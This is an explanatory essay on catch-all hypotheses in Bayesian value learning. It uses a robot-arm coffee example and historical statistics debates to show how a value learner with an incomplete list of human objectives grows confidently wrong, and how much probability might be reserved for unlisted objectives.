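# Reserving probability for objectives an AI cannot represent: catch-all hypotheses in Bayesian value learning

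## Value learning and the objectives a model leaves out

In value learning, an AI agent learns what people want by observing them, instead of being given a finished goal. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible human objectives, updates it on human behaviour, and uses it to choose actions while it continues to learn. It can assign probability only to objectives its model can express, which make up its hypothesis space, and what a person actually wants may lie outside that space. One remedy, which statisticians and philosophers of science discussed long before anyone proposed value learners, is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". But the agent still has to choose particular actions, and it is not obvious how probability on an objective it cannot state could favour one action over another.

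The case for value learning is that goals are hard to write down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. His reason is that people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs. If they cannot, designers cannot be sure that the list of candidate objectives they give a machine is complete.

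Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the strongest version of value learning. The AI learns an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much people want them) from human behaviour, and then maximizes it, perhaps far more capably than any human could. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data for the sake of argument. Even then, the AI could not learn an objective outside its model, because more data only helps it choose among the utility functions it can already express.

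### Learning an objective from behaviour

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk while a person beside it occasionally pushes the arm to correct it. The designers gave the robot two candidate objectives. Under objective A the person wants the shortest path, and under objective B the person wants the cup to stay clear of an open laptop. The robot sorts every push into one of three types, and its model of the person assigns each type a probability under each objective. The probabilities in this example are invented.

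| Push | Under A (short path) | Under B (clear of the laptop) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens the path | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Moves away from the laptop | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Presses down | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each column gives a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence under a hypothesis. No entry is zero, because people slip and change their minds. A downward press is a stray movement under either objective, but it is slightly less rare under B, perhaps because someone who leans over to steer the arm around a laptop is more likely to put weight on the arm.

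Before any push the robot needs a prior, its starting probability for each objective. Let it be one half each. After a push, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the revised probability. For an objective $U$ and data $D$,

$$P(U \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(D)},$$

where $P(D)$ is the sum of the numerators over all the objectives in the hypothesis space and serves to make the posterior probabilities add up to one. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from the laptop. For A the numerator is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The sum is 0.40, so the robot now gives B a probability of 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5%.

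Researchers call this Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. Ramachandran and Amir gave the earliest Bayesian formulation in 2007, according to *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with a likelihood that depends on how good each human action would be under the candidate reward. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the action's value under the objective and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. With $\beta = 1$, the column for A in the table would follow if a path-shortening push were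 worth about 2.1 units more than either of the others, since $e^{2.1}$ is roughly 8. The designer may choose another model of the person, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit that each choice gives a different likelihood function. So the posterior depends on both the designer's list of objectives and the designer's model of how a person with each objective behaves.

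The agent then has to act. Say that the robot can take the direct route past the laptop or a detour around it, and that the direct route is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, the detour 0 under A and 1 under B. At 87.5% for B the detour has an expected utility of 0.875 and the direct route 0.125, and the robot takes the detour. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave this way of choosing a clear general form. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action

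$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid e, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

Here $e$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $h$ is a complete history that might follow if it now does $a$. The inner sum scores one such history by every utility function in the agent's pool, weighting each by its probability given that history. The outer sum averages over the possible histories. The weights depend on all of $h$, including future observations, so an action can score well because it will bring in evidence about the right utility function.

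Dewey claims that value learners can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, as long as designers give them an idea of what counts as evidence about it. This can only hold for utility functions in the pool, because the inner sum has no term for any other function, whatever the person does.

### Realizability

In statistics, realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the true hypothesis. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when theories of rational agents treat the agent as standing outside its world. It defines realizability for a Bayesian agent as the assumption that the prior gives nonzero probability to the environment that actually generates the observations. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth".

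Demski and Garrabrant begin their argument against relying on the assumption with the agent's size. A person playing a video game can in principle hold in mind the entire game and every other game it might be. But an agent in the real world is part of what it is trying to model and therefore smaller, so it cannot store an exact model of the whole, let alone many exact models from which to rule out the false ones. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is uncomputable, so no machine inside a computable world could run it.

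The argument from an agent's size concerns models of the world, and it does not carry over to objectives unchanged. "Keep the cup low" is a short instruction that a small agent could easily represent. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that an agent smaller than its world might have the right description of it and only fail to work out the consequences. But designers cannot guarantee realizability by including every hypothesis, because a bounded agent cannot hold them all, so somebody has to decide which to include. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) goes further and claims that any model will by definition fail to capture the motive behind some human actions, however much its designers enlarge it. The paper gives no proof, though it is hard to think of a household robot to which the claim would not apply.

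A Bayesian learner keeps some guarantees without realizability. A forecaster's loss on an event can be measured as the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. Over any run of data, a Bayesian learner that starts with prior probability $p$ on a hypothesis will lose at most $\log(1/p)$ more than that hypothesis would have, so it predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis on its list. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the posterior can oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be poor. A person's objective is a hidden quantity, since the agent can only infer it from pushes.

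Formal work on value learning still mostly assumes that the human's true preferences are among those the model can represent. Its standard model is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a reward that depends on preferences only the human knows. Seven years after *Embedded Agency* appeared, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still begins with a preference space of a fixed size $N$, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) begins with a set of possible goal parameters and a prior that both players know. These are ordinary simplifications for proving theorems, and the theorems hold for people whose preferences are in the set. Other researchers drop the assumption. In infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose models cannot capture their world, an agent evaluates actions by their worst outcomes over sets of hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian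 Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents a first proof-of-concept implementation for small decision problems with finitely many outcomes.

### Three ways to leave an objective out

"The true objective is missing" can describe three quite different situations, and the remedy for one does nothing for another.

The designer may have written the objective down and given it too little probability. If the prior is exactly zero, the posterior stays zero however strong the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. A tiny positive prior is much less serious. If an objective starts at 0.1% and every push the person makes is four times as probable under it as under any of its rivals, five pushes multiply its odds by 1,024 and bring its probability to about 50%. A designer can fix a zero prior immediately by making it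 positive, because the objective is already on the list.

The objective may also be on the list with a reasonable prior while the data never bear on it. If a robot's model has a term for the distance to an overhead rack and nobody ever carries anything near a rack, the data cannot distinguish people who care about racks from people who do not. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a harder variant, in which the person gives demonstrations but ignores some of the features that matter. In one simulated scene, similar to the example here, an arm carries a coffee cup over a surface with a laptop on it. The relevant features are the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. A simulated human gives ten demonstrations and neglects some of these features. The resulting posterior on the neglected features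 is misleading, because the arm always passes the person at some distance, whether or not anyone chose it.

Their robot uses an existing method to identify which features the demonstrations neglected. It discards what it had inferred about the weights on those features, making its distribution over them flat, and keeps what it learned about the rest. Then it asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories. Since nearly all its remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, the most informative pairs differ in those features. In simulation, this prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. Inverse reward design, which treats a designer's written objective as evidence about the intended one, also handles objectives that the model can express but the data have not tested. Both methods require the relevant feature to be among the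 model's candidate features. Merker and colleagues assume a set of candidate features at the start, which includes height above the table.

The problem is different when the robot has no feature for height. Most robots of this kind represent an objective as a weighted sum of features. If the features are path length and distance from the laptop, the robot can represent infinitely many objectives, one for every way of weighting the two, but none of them concerns height, so there is no prior to raise. Asking the person does not help either, because two trajectories that differ only in height look identical to the robot, and an answer about them would be uninformative. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who guides a household robot to treat breakable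 things gently when the robot has no model of fragility. The paper considers a richer space of objectives insufficient, because even complex models carry no guarantee of covering everything, and a robot that keeps refitting its space to the data risks overfitting to the most recent data. Only this last situation, in which the model has no features that express what the person wants, calls for probability on an objective that the agent cannot state.

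*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection than any of these cases. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If Berlin was right, a person may have no true utility function. Uncertainty about whether one exists differs from uncertainty about which one it is, and a longer list of candidate objectives would not help with it. The cup example assumes an easier case, in which the person has a definite wish that any bystander could put into a sentence.

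### Three presses on the arm

The person beside the robot wants it to carry the cup low, close to the desk. The robot's sensors register a downward press without difficulty, but its hypothesis space contains no objective under which lower is better. The person presses down, sees no improvement, and presses down twice more. Treating the three presses as independent, the robot multiplies:

- for A, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005
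- for B, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0040

The two add up to 0.0045, so the robot's probability for B, that the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, is 0.0040 / 0.0045, or about 89%. That probability rose from 50% to 67% with the first press, to 80% with the second and to 89% with the third, and ten presses would take it past 99.9%. With the route values given earlier, the robot takes the detour at the same height as before. The cup is still too high and now takes longer to arrive, so the person has good reason to press again, and each press makes the robot more confident in B.

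The arithmetic is correct, but dividing by 0.0045 hides the problem. Before the first press, the robot's model gave three downward presses in a row a probability of less than half a percent. Both objectives predicted the presses badly, though B gave them eight times the probability that A did. Bayes' rule keeps that eight-to-one ratio and divides out the low overall probability, which was the only sign that something was missing. The result is hard to tell from genuine learning. One push away from the laptop, by someone who cares about it, brought the robot's probability for B to 87.5%, while three presses by someone who doesn't care about it at all brought that probability to 89%. Bobu and colleagues, whose robot-arm experiments are the model for this example, attribute the error to the fact that such learners treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct and never consider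 whether any is.

The guarantee on predictive loss holds throughout but gives no protection, because it only ensures that the robot forecasts the presses almost as well as its best hypothesis, B, which is wrong about the person. In bits (logarithms to base 2), B loses about 7.0 on the three presses and the robot loses about 7.8. The difference of 0.8 is within the limit of 1 bit that a prior of one half allows.

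The same thing happens in far more general settings. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) analyses Thompson sampling, a rule by which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. When the truth is outside a finite set of hypotheses, probability concentrates at an exponential rate on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is roughly how much more surprising the data are on average under a hypothesis than under the truth. If several fit equally well, the posterior may cycle among them indefinitely. Total regret, the shortfall against the best possible choices, grows in proportion to time, so the agent keeps losing a constant amount per decision however long it learns. The paper's results also suggest that, under some structural conditions, a learner with a somewhat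 wrong model stays close to optimal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses how performance degrades when a robot that infers what a person wants has the wrong model of the features that person cares about.

A Bayesian can defend the figure of 89% as the correct probability of B given that either A or B is right. Statisticians argued over this defence in a discussion published in 1962. G. A. Barnard told Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, that probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only when the list is complete, and that it is "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Savage agreed about the danger, but answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". Dennis Lindley added that a posterior holds only on condition that nothing new turns up, and that one could bet on it. Barnard replied that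 this would be safe only for someone who knew that the condition was true. The robot has to move the arm without knowing whether it is.

In a value learner, Savage's "something else" becomes the catch-all hypothesis that none of the represented objectives is correct. The probability the agent assigns to it is its residual credence. A robot with some residual credence can shift belief to the catch-all when the presses fit neither A nor B. But to do this with Bayes' rule, it needs a likelihood for the catch-all, as it does for every other hypothesis. Barnard had raised this problem with Savage, because nobody knows the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

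## Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis and updating it

A designer can add the catch-all to the coffee robot's model in one line, as a hypothesis C that the person wants neither A (the short path) nor B (a path clear of the laptop). If the person has a single definite objective, exactly one of A, B and C is true, so their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the designer gives C a probability of 0.1, called the robot's residual credence, and splits the rest equally, so that A and B start at 0.45 each.

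Updating C by Bayes' rule requires a prior and a likelihood for each kind of push, as it does for A and B. Writers have proposed several ways to handle the prior, including leaving it unspecified, but the likelihood is much harder to handle.

### The prior

Lindley, who defended conditional posteriors against Barnard in the discussion published in 1962, later argued for a positive prior. He called the principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes his argument that one should "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", because no data can raise a prior of zero. One in a million is enough, but a prior of zero would stay at zero even if an army of astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

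Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* states the rule in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a statement's probability and the probability of its negation. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log odds, which no finite run of observations can reach or change. A robot that starts with 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B has given the catch-all a probability of zero, even if its designer didn't mean to claim that nothing was missing.

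Cromwell's rule requires a positive probability but does not specify its size. In the transcript that *G.A. Barnard* reproduces, Lindley called his own prior for other hypotheses ε, the letter mathematicians use for very small quantities. Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1 and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony included a catch-all in his 1970 essay "Scientific Inference" but advised against giving it a number. According to Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), Shimony held that science has proved difficult and frustrating, so explicitly proposed hypotheses deserve fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. His "tempering condition", which he restates in *Vindication*, sets a limit in the other direction by requiring every seriously proposed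 hypothesis to have a prior high enough for an investigation to end in its acceptance. In the same reply he warns that if suspicion of unspecified biases undermined every test of a hypothesis, scepticism would block inquiry. The designer of a value learner needs both limits, because a robot with no residual credence cannot doubt its list, and one with too much may never become confident enough in A or B to move the cup.

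The case for not giving the catch-all a number is that a designer has nothing to base it on. People who know offices can judge whether a colleague is more likely to care about speed or about a laptop because they can compare the two wishes, but the catch-all has no content to compare with anything. This worry is reasonable but should not decide the matter by itself, since designers could look at how often earlier lists of objectives turned out to be incomplete. A rough figure from such records would be better than none for a robot that has to act.

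### The likelihood

The person now presses down three times, wanting the cup carried low. As before, A gives each press a probability of 0.1 and B gives it 0.2. Write $q$ for the probability that C gives each press, and treat the presses as independent. The numerators in Bayes' rule are:

- for A, 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.00045
- for B, 0.45 × 0.2³ = 0.00360
- for C, 0.10 × $q$³

Dividing C's numerator by the sum of all three gives the residual credence after the presses:

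$$P(C \mid \text{three presses}) = \frac{0.10\,q^3}{0.00405 + 0.10\,q^3}.$$

| Chance C gives each press | Residual credence | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The prior and the evidence are the same in every row, but the robot becomes almost certain that its list is complete in the first row and that something is missing in the last. C gives no reason to prefer either conclusion, because it covers both someone who wants the cup low, who will press down often, and someone who wants the cup to travel slowly, who may hardly ever press down. Barnard made the same complaint about the penny, that one needs a well-defined hypothesis to get a probability for the data.

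As the presses continue, the credence in A becomes negligible, leaving B, which gives each press probability 0.2, and C, which gives it probability $q$. If $q$ is below 0.2, the credence in C eventually falls towards zero, and if $q$ is above 0.2, it rises towards one. The statement "neither A nor B" doesn't specify $q$, so it doesn't determine whether a long run of presses counts for or against a missing objective.

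Lindley's example doesn't show this difficulty because the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese makes a prediction. It gives a very high probability to astronauts bringing back cheese, so a prior of one in a million can grow if they do. Cromwell's rule helps only hypotheses that make predictions, however silly they are. A catch-all needs a likelihood before evidence can raise its probability, whether its prior is one in a million or one in ten.

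Salmon calls the likelihood on the catch-all "totally intractable". He points out that the catch-all is logically equivalent to an "or" statement joining every hypothesis that scientists are not taking seriously, including those nobody has thought of. Some of these would entail the evidence, and so give it a probability of one, but we can't infer from this how probable the evidence is given the whole "or" statement. He argues that working this out would require guessing the future history of science.

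A smaller version of the problem arises for any hypothesis that combines several others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is some whole percentage, and the hypothesis that this chance is above 65%. That hypothesis covers 35 simpler ones, from 66% to 100%, but does not specify how probable each one is. If all 35 are equally probable, the probability of heads on the next toss is 83%. If nearly all the probability is on the lowest, it is about 66%. Because the components are known, the answer must at least lie between 66% and 100%. The components of a catch-all cannot be listed, so the only certain limits are 0 and 1.

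Looking inside C shows the same thing. Suppose C covers only two wishes, although it is meant to stand for objectives the AI cannot represent. One is to keep the cup low, which gives each press a probability of 0.8, and the other is to carry it slowly, which gives each press 0.1. If the two are equally probable at the start, three presses have a probability of (0.8³ + 0.1³) / 2, or about 0.26, under C, and the residual credence rises to 86%. If "low" starts with only 1% of the weight within C, the residual credence rises to 13%.

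The two-wish version also shows that a fixed $q$ is wrong in principle. With equal weights, the first press has a probability of 0.45 under C. That press makes "low" the likelier of the two wishes, which raises the probability of the second press to about 0.72. Cubing 0.45 would understate the evidence and leave the residual credence at 69%. The presses are independent given any particular wish but not given C, because each one is a clue to which unnamed wish is the true one. The catch-all is for wishes that nobody has been able to write down, so a designer who could write "low: 0.8" would add it to the list as a represented objective.

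Designers can still pick a convention, and the obvious one is to spread C's probability evenly over the types of push. This gives one third to each and produces the middle row of the table. Some working robots use a flat likelihood of this kind. Its advantage over the extremes is that the catch-all loses credence to any objective that predicts well. After three pushes away from the laptop, each of which has probability 0.7 under B, the credence in C falls from 10% to about 2%.

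The flat rule depends, however, on how the designer sorts the pushes. If the software distinguished six types of push, with "down" still one of them, C would give each push a probability of one sixth. Three pushes would then leave the residual credence at about 10%, where it began, and further pushes would lower it, although nothing about the person has changed. A flat likelihood is also the model of a person who acts at random, the case $\beta = 0$ in the rule for human choice described earlier. A robot using this likelihood cannot distinguish someone with a steady wish that the robot cannot express from someone whose pushes mean nothing.

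The last row of the table appeals to designers for a different reason. Whatever the person does, some imaginable objective would have made it certain. This doesn't justify giving C a probability of one for whatever happens, because C's probabilities over the three types of push would then add up to three. The catch-all would also gain credence from evidence that one of the named objectives predicted well. After three pushes away from the laptop, the residual credence would rise from 10% to 39%, although B had explained them all. A catch-all can legitimately give 1 to downward presses, but only if its designer fixed that number in advance and accepts that every other push gets 0.

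### Carrying the unknowns as symbols

If no number is defensible, a designer might leave the unknown quantities in the formula as symbols without values, as the "vocal" version of open-minded Bayesianism does. Open-minded Bayesianism treats each hypothesis as a set of probability functions over the possible evidence, and the catch-all as the set of all functions that belong to none of the named hypotheses. In the vocal version, the catch-all has an unspecified prior $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and gives the evidence an unspecified probability $x$. Each named hypothesis gets the prior it would have had without a catch-all, multiplied by $1 - \tau$.

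For the cup, where A and B would otherwise have started at one half each, three presses give

$$P(B \mid \text{three presses}) = \frac{(1-\tau)\times 0.0040}{(1-\tau)\times 0.0045 + \tau x}.$$

Even without a numerical value, the expression bounds B's probability. Increasing $\tau x$ can only lower it, so the 89% that the robot reached without a catch-all is a ceiling. If the designer sets $\tau = 0.10$ and leaves $x$ open, B's probability lies between 3% and 89%. If the designer sets neither, the lower limit drops to zero. B remains eight times as probable as A, because the unknown term appears in both denominators and cancels in their ratio.

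The vocal version makes explicit what the designer does not know, but the unspecified factors spread to every probability in the model, which its proponents accept. A philosopher describing how scientists ought to reason may be able to accept this too, but a robot arm comparing two routes needs a further rule for choosing when it has only a range of possible values.

### Small priors do not make the catch-all safe to ignore

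Many Bayesians have argued that the catch-all's missing likelihood does not matter. Savage admitted that the probability of a datum given "something else" would be particularly vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality". But he thought the catch-all was workable if one could say in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. A small prior multiplied by any likelihood is still small, so the vague term seems to have little effect on the answer.

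*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that this argument fails, though part of it is true. Suppose we drop the least probable rivals of a theory $T$, which together hold less than a tiny fraction $\delta$ of the probability that $T$ is false. No likelihood exceeds 1, so dropping them changes the probability of the evidence given that $T$ is false by at most $\delta$ in absolute terms.

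The posterior is not, because it depends on how that likelihood compares with the likelihood of $T$, and both may be far smaller than $\delta$. Their main example is an urn with $10^{15}$ balls, filled according to how many flips a fair coin took to land heads. If the first heads came on flip 1, theory A holds, and every ball is labelled "A" except one labelled "Z". If it came on flip 2, theory B holds, and every ball is labelled "B" except one "Z", and so on through the alphabet. Flip 26 gives theory Z, under which every ball is labelled "Z". If 26 flips produced no heads, the process started again. Theory A therefore has a prior of about one half, and theory Z a prior of about one in 67 million.

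Now someone draws a ball at random, and it is a "Z". The chance of this was one in $10^{15}$ under A and every other theory except Z, under which it was certain. The posterior of theory A falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. (The paper gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, but its own inputs give the smaller figure.) If a statistician had dropped the three least probable theories before starting, because together they held less than a millionth of the probability that A is false, the posterior of A would still be one half.

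Dropping theory Z lowers the likelihood of "not A" from about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵. The posterior depends on the ratio between these numbers, about 30 million, rather than on their negligible difference.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore improbable rivals only if some theory kept in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable or every omitted theory makes it improbable. The coffee robot's calculation meets neither condition. Its best objective, B, gives the evidence a probability of 0.008 after three presses and about one in ten million after ten. The omitted objective "keep the cup low" makes the presses very likely. If it had been on the list with a prior of one in a million and a probability of 0.8 for each press, ten presses would have raised its probability to about 68%, whereas without it they raise B's above 99.9%.

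The result shows that leaving out the catch-all can be a serious mistake, but it does not supply the missing likelihood. In the urn example, the rules for filling the urn fix the probability of a "Z" ball under every theory. A second example in the paper looks closer to a true catch-all. In it, satellite photographs unexpectedly show that the Earth is a tetrahedron, a theory so implausible that nobody had mentioned it. The probability that the Earth is a sphere resting on nothing starts at 0.999999 and should fall to about one in a thousand, but a calculation that omits the tetrahedron leaves it at 0.99999. The list of theories ends with a residual one, that all the others are false. The paper gets its figures by assuming that every theory apart from the tetrahedron, including the residual one, makes the photographs very improbable. So the example has to stipulate a likelihood for its own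 catch-all to get an answer.

### Comparing only the named objectives

Salmon also considered it illegitimate to ignore the likelihood on the catch-all. His way out was to ask a question whose answer does not depend on it. Write Bayes' rule for two named hypotheses and divide one by the other. Both have the same denominator, which is the only place where the catch-all appears, so it cancels. For the cup, with $E$ standing for the three presses,

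$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid A)} = \frac{0.45}{0.45}\times\frac{0.008}{0.001} = 8.$$

Salmon took the idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that scientists never evaluate a theory in isolation and abandon an old one only when a rival is available. If science consists of choices between available theories, the ratio is all that scientists need. In Salmon's view, the catch-all is not a genuine hypothesis, so it is not one of the theories they choose between.

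Open-minded Bayesianism has a "silent" version that works similarly. It gives the catch-all no prior or likelihood, not even as symbols, and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses under consideration. Savage had described the same procedure with an example from chemistry. A chemist who asks for the melting point of californium has assumed that it has one, although it might turn straight into gas when heated or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' rule gives a distribution over melting points, conditional on there being one, without using any probability for the alternatives.

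For the coffee robot, the silent version gives B a probability of 89%, conditional on A or B being right. The robot reached the same figure by the same arithmetic without a catch-all, and the only difference is that the condition is now stated. Stating it matters because a human reader may notice that it looks doubtful. Proponents of the approach illustrate this with a food inspector who assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a dirty one 20%. She tests five dishes and all are positive. Relative to her two hypotheses, the kitchen is almost certainly dirty. But even a dirty kitchen would produce this result only about three times in ten thousand, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. She then switches to the vocal version long enough to give this new hypothesis a share of the catch-all's probability.

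Her suspicion prompts the search for a new hypothesis, but the approach treats both the suspicion and the decision to search as external to the model. A robot that runs the silent version has no such suspicion unless its designer builds a separate test.

Salmon gives a historical case in which the ratio would have been a poor guide. For most of the nineteenth century physicists preferred the wave theory of light to the particle theory, with good reason, since the wave theory explained diffraction and polarization. In 1831 the optician David Brewster objected that it could not explain his discovery that certain gases block light of one precise wavelength while letting through light of very nearly the same wavelength. The particle theory, which he favoured, could not explain this either. Both theories made this absorption improbable, so comparing them would have shown only which failed less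 badly. Salmon remarks that with hindsight "the catchall hypothesis was looking very strong at this point", because explaining the absorption took a new physics of atoms. He also says that his formulas evaluate theories only against each other.

A defender of the ratio can reply that Brewster's contemporaries lost little by using the wave theory until something better came along. That seems right, since the wave theory continued to predict most optical phenomena well. It is less clear that a robot would lose little by using a wrong objective in the meantime, because the error may be exactly what the person beside it is trying to correct.

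### Whether a robot can act on a ratio

Barnard said at the end of his exchange with Savage and Lindley that likelihood could support odds of two to one on one hypothesis against another, but could not give the odds on a hypothesis "against the rest of the universe". Whether a value learner needs those odds depends on what it has to choose between.

The expected utility of an action $a$ now has three terms:

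$$EU(a) = P(A)\,U_A(a) + P(B)\,U_B(a) + P(C)\,U_C(a).$$

With each route worth 1 under the objective it suits and 0 under the other, as before, subtracting one route's expected utility from the other's gives

$$EU(\text{detour}) - EU(\text{direct}) = P(B) - P(A) + P(C)\,[\,U_C(\text{detour}) - U_C(\text{direct})\,].$$

Suppose the two routes are equally good or bad if neither named objective is right. The bracket is then zero, and the robot should take the detour whenever B is more probable than A. The ratio of eight is enough to show this, so Salmon's escape works and no absolute probability is needed. But the residual credence then has no effect on what the robot does. It takes the detour, at the same height as before, whether it gives the catch-all a probability of 0.003 or 0.96.

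The robot now has a third option, to stop and wait for instructions. Stopping is worth 0.6 whatever the person wants, because it wastes time but does no damage, and both routes are worth nothing if C is true. These values are invented, like the others. A robot that uses only the ratio, or the silent version, treats A and B as the whole list. It values the detour at 0.89, so it never stops. A robot that includes the catch-all has to multiply that value by the absolute probability that A or B is true. With the three likelihoods in the table, the detour is worth 0.89, 0.46 or 0.03, so the robot takes the detour in the first case and stops in the other two.

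The robot stops if C gives each push a probability above about 0.27, and otherwise carries on. A flat likelihood over three types of push gives one third, so the robot stops. Over four types it gives one quarter, so the detour is worth 0.64 and the robot carries on. The robot's decision can therefore depend on how an engineer divided the pushes into categories, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

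I. J. Good, another Bayesian who took part in the discussion, suggested making a conditional bet, which is void if its condition turns out false. Barnard replied that one can do that, "but that is not what we are aiming at". The robot cannot void its actions in this way. If neither A nor B is right, it has still taken the detour or spilled the coffee. Barnard had also argued that two probabilities of one third, calculated from different lists of alternatives, need not justify the same action. A robot that acts whenever its conditional confidence passes 85% would act on 89% whether that figure came from a list of two objectives or a carefully researched list of fifty.

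The robot can therefore compare actions by expected utility without an absolute probability for the catch-all only if the available actions would all be equally good under it. Otherwise, it needs that probability and a value for each action under an objective that nobody has stated. The example assumed those values.

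## Deciding how much probability to reserve

The coffee robot began with a residual credence of 0.1 only because the calculation required a starting value. To justify a value, a designer has to know what it is the probability of. The catch-all is the hypothesis that no listed objective is correct, and "correct" can mean two things. An objective may match everything the person cares about, or it may only rank the currently available actions in the order the person would. Hardly any list contains an objective that is correct in the first sense, but a list of two may contain one that ranks the day's options correctly almost every day.

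### Two readings of the residual credence

Suppose the robot has no feature for forty things an office worker might care about when it moves a cup, such as the cup's height, its speed and the noise of the arm. A given worker cares about each with probability 0.2. Each one the worker cares about has a 1% chance, on any single trip, of making a different action best. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the forty concerns as independent.

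The completeness reading of the residual credence is the probability that the worker cares about at least one of the forty, which is 1 − 0.8⁴⁰, or about 99.99%. The decision reading is the probability that at least one of them changes the best action on this trip, which is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.01)⁴⁰, or about 7.7%.

The decision reading also needs a stated period. The probability that an omission changes the best action at least once rises to 99.97% over 250 trips, so a designer who wants a figure for a year of unsupervised work should not use the figure for a single trip.

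A robot can use either reading, as long as its probability and its values for the actions use the same one. The earlier example made both routes worthless if the catch-all was true, which makes sense only if the omission affects the choice of route. Suppose the robot gives B a probability of 87.5% if its list is good enough for this trip. With 7.7% on the catch-all, the detour is worth 0.875 × 0.923, or 0.81, so the robot prefers it to stopping, which is worth 0.6. If the designer enters 99.99% and keeps the routes worthless, the detour is worth almost nothing and the robot always stops. Entering 99.99% would do no harm if the designer also recorded that most omissions don't change how the routes rank, because the detour would again be worth 0.81.

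Philosophers of science make a similar choice when they count theories. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) count theories that make the same predictions as one, and do not count a theory as new if it differs only in the value of a parameter. They ask whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations, because anyone could produce endless rivals to a true theory by adding meaningless variables. The same convention suits a value learner, because two objectives that rank every available action alike lead to the same choices, and a designer who counts them separately will reserve too much probability.

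### The track record of incomplete lists

The reserved probability could be based on how often people in a similar position have left something out. The philosopher Kyle Stanford collected examples of this from the history of science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). As Magnus (2009) sets out the argument in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their successful theories, so present scientists are failing to do so too. The conclusion is that we should not believe present theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference, which means ruling out every rival but one and accepting the survivor.

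Eliminative inference works when the list of rivals is complete. If one of five people in a secluded manor committed a murder, clearing four of them shows that the fifth did it. Stanford accepts many everyday inferences of this kind. He doubts only that scientists can list all the serious possibilities about remote subjects such as the constitution of matter or the distant past. A serious rival that nobody has yet formulated is called an unconceived alternative. A value learner with a fixed list makes the same kind of inference gradually when it shifts probability from one listed objective to another.

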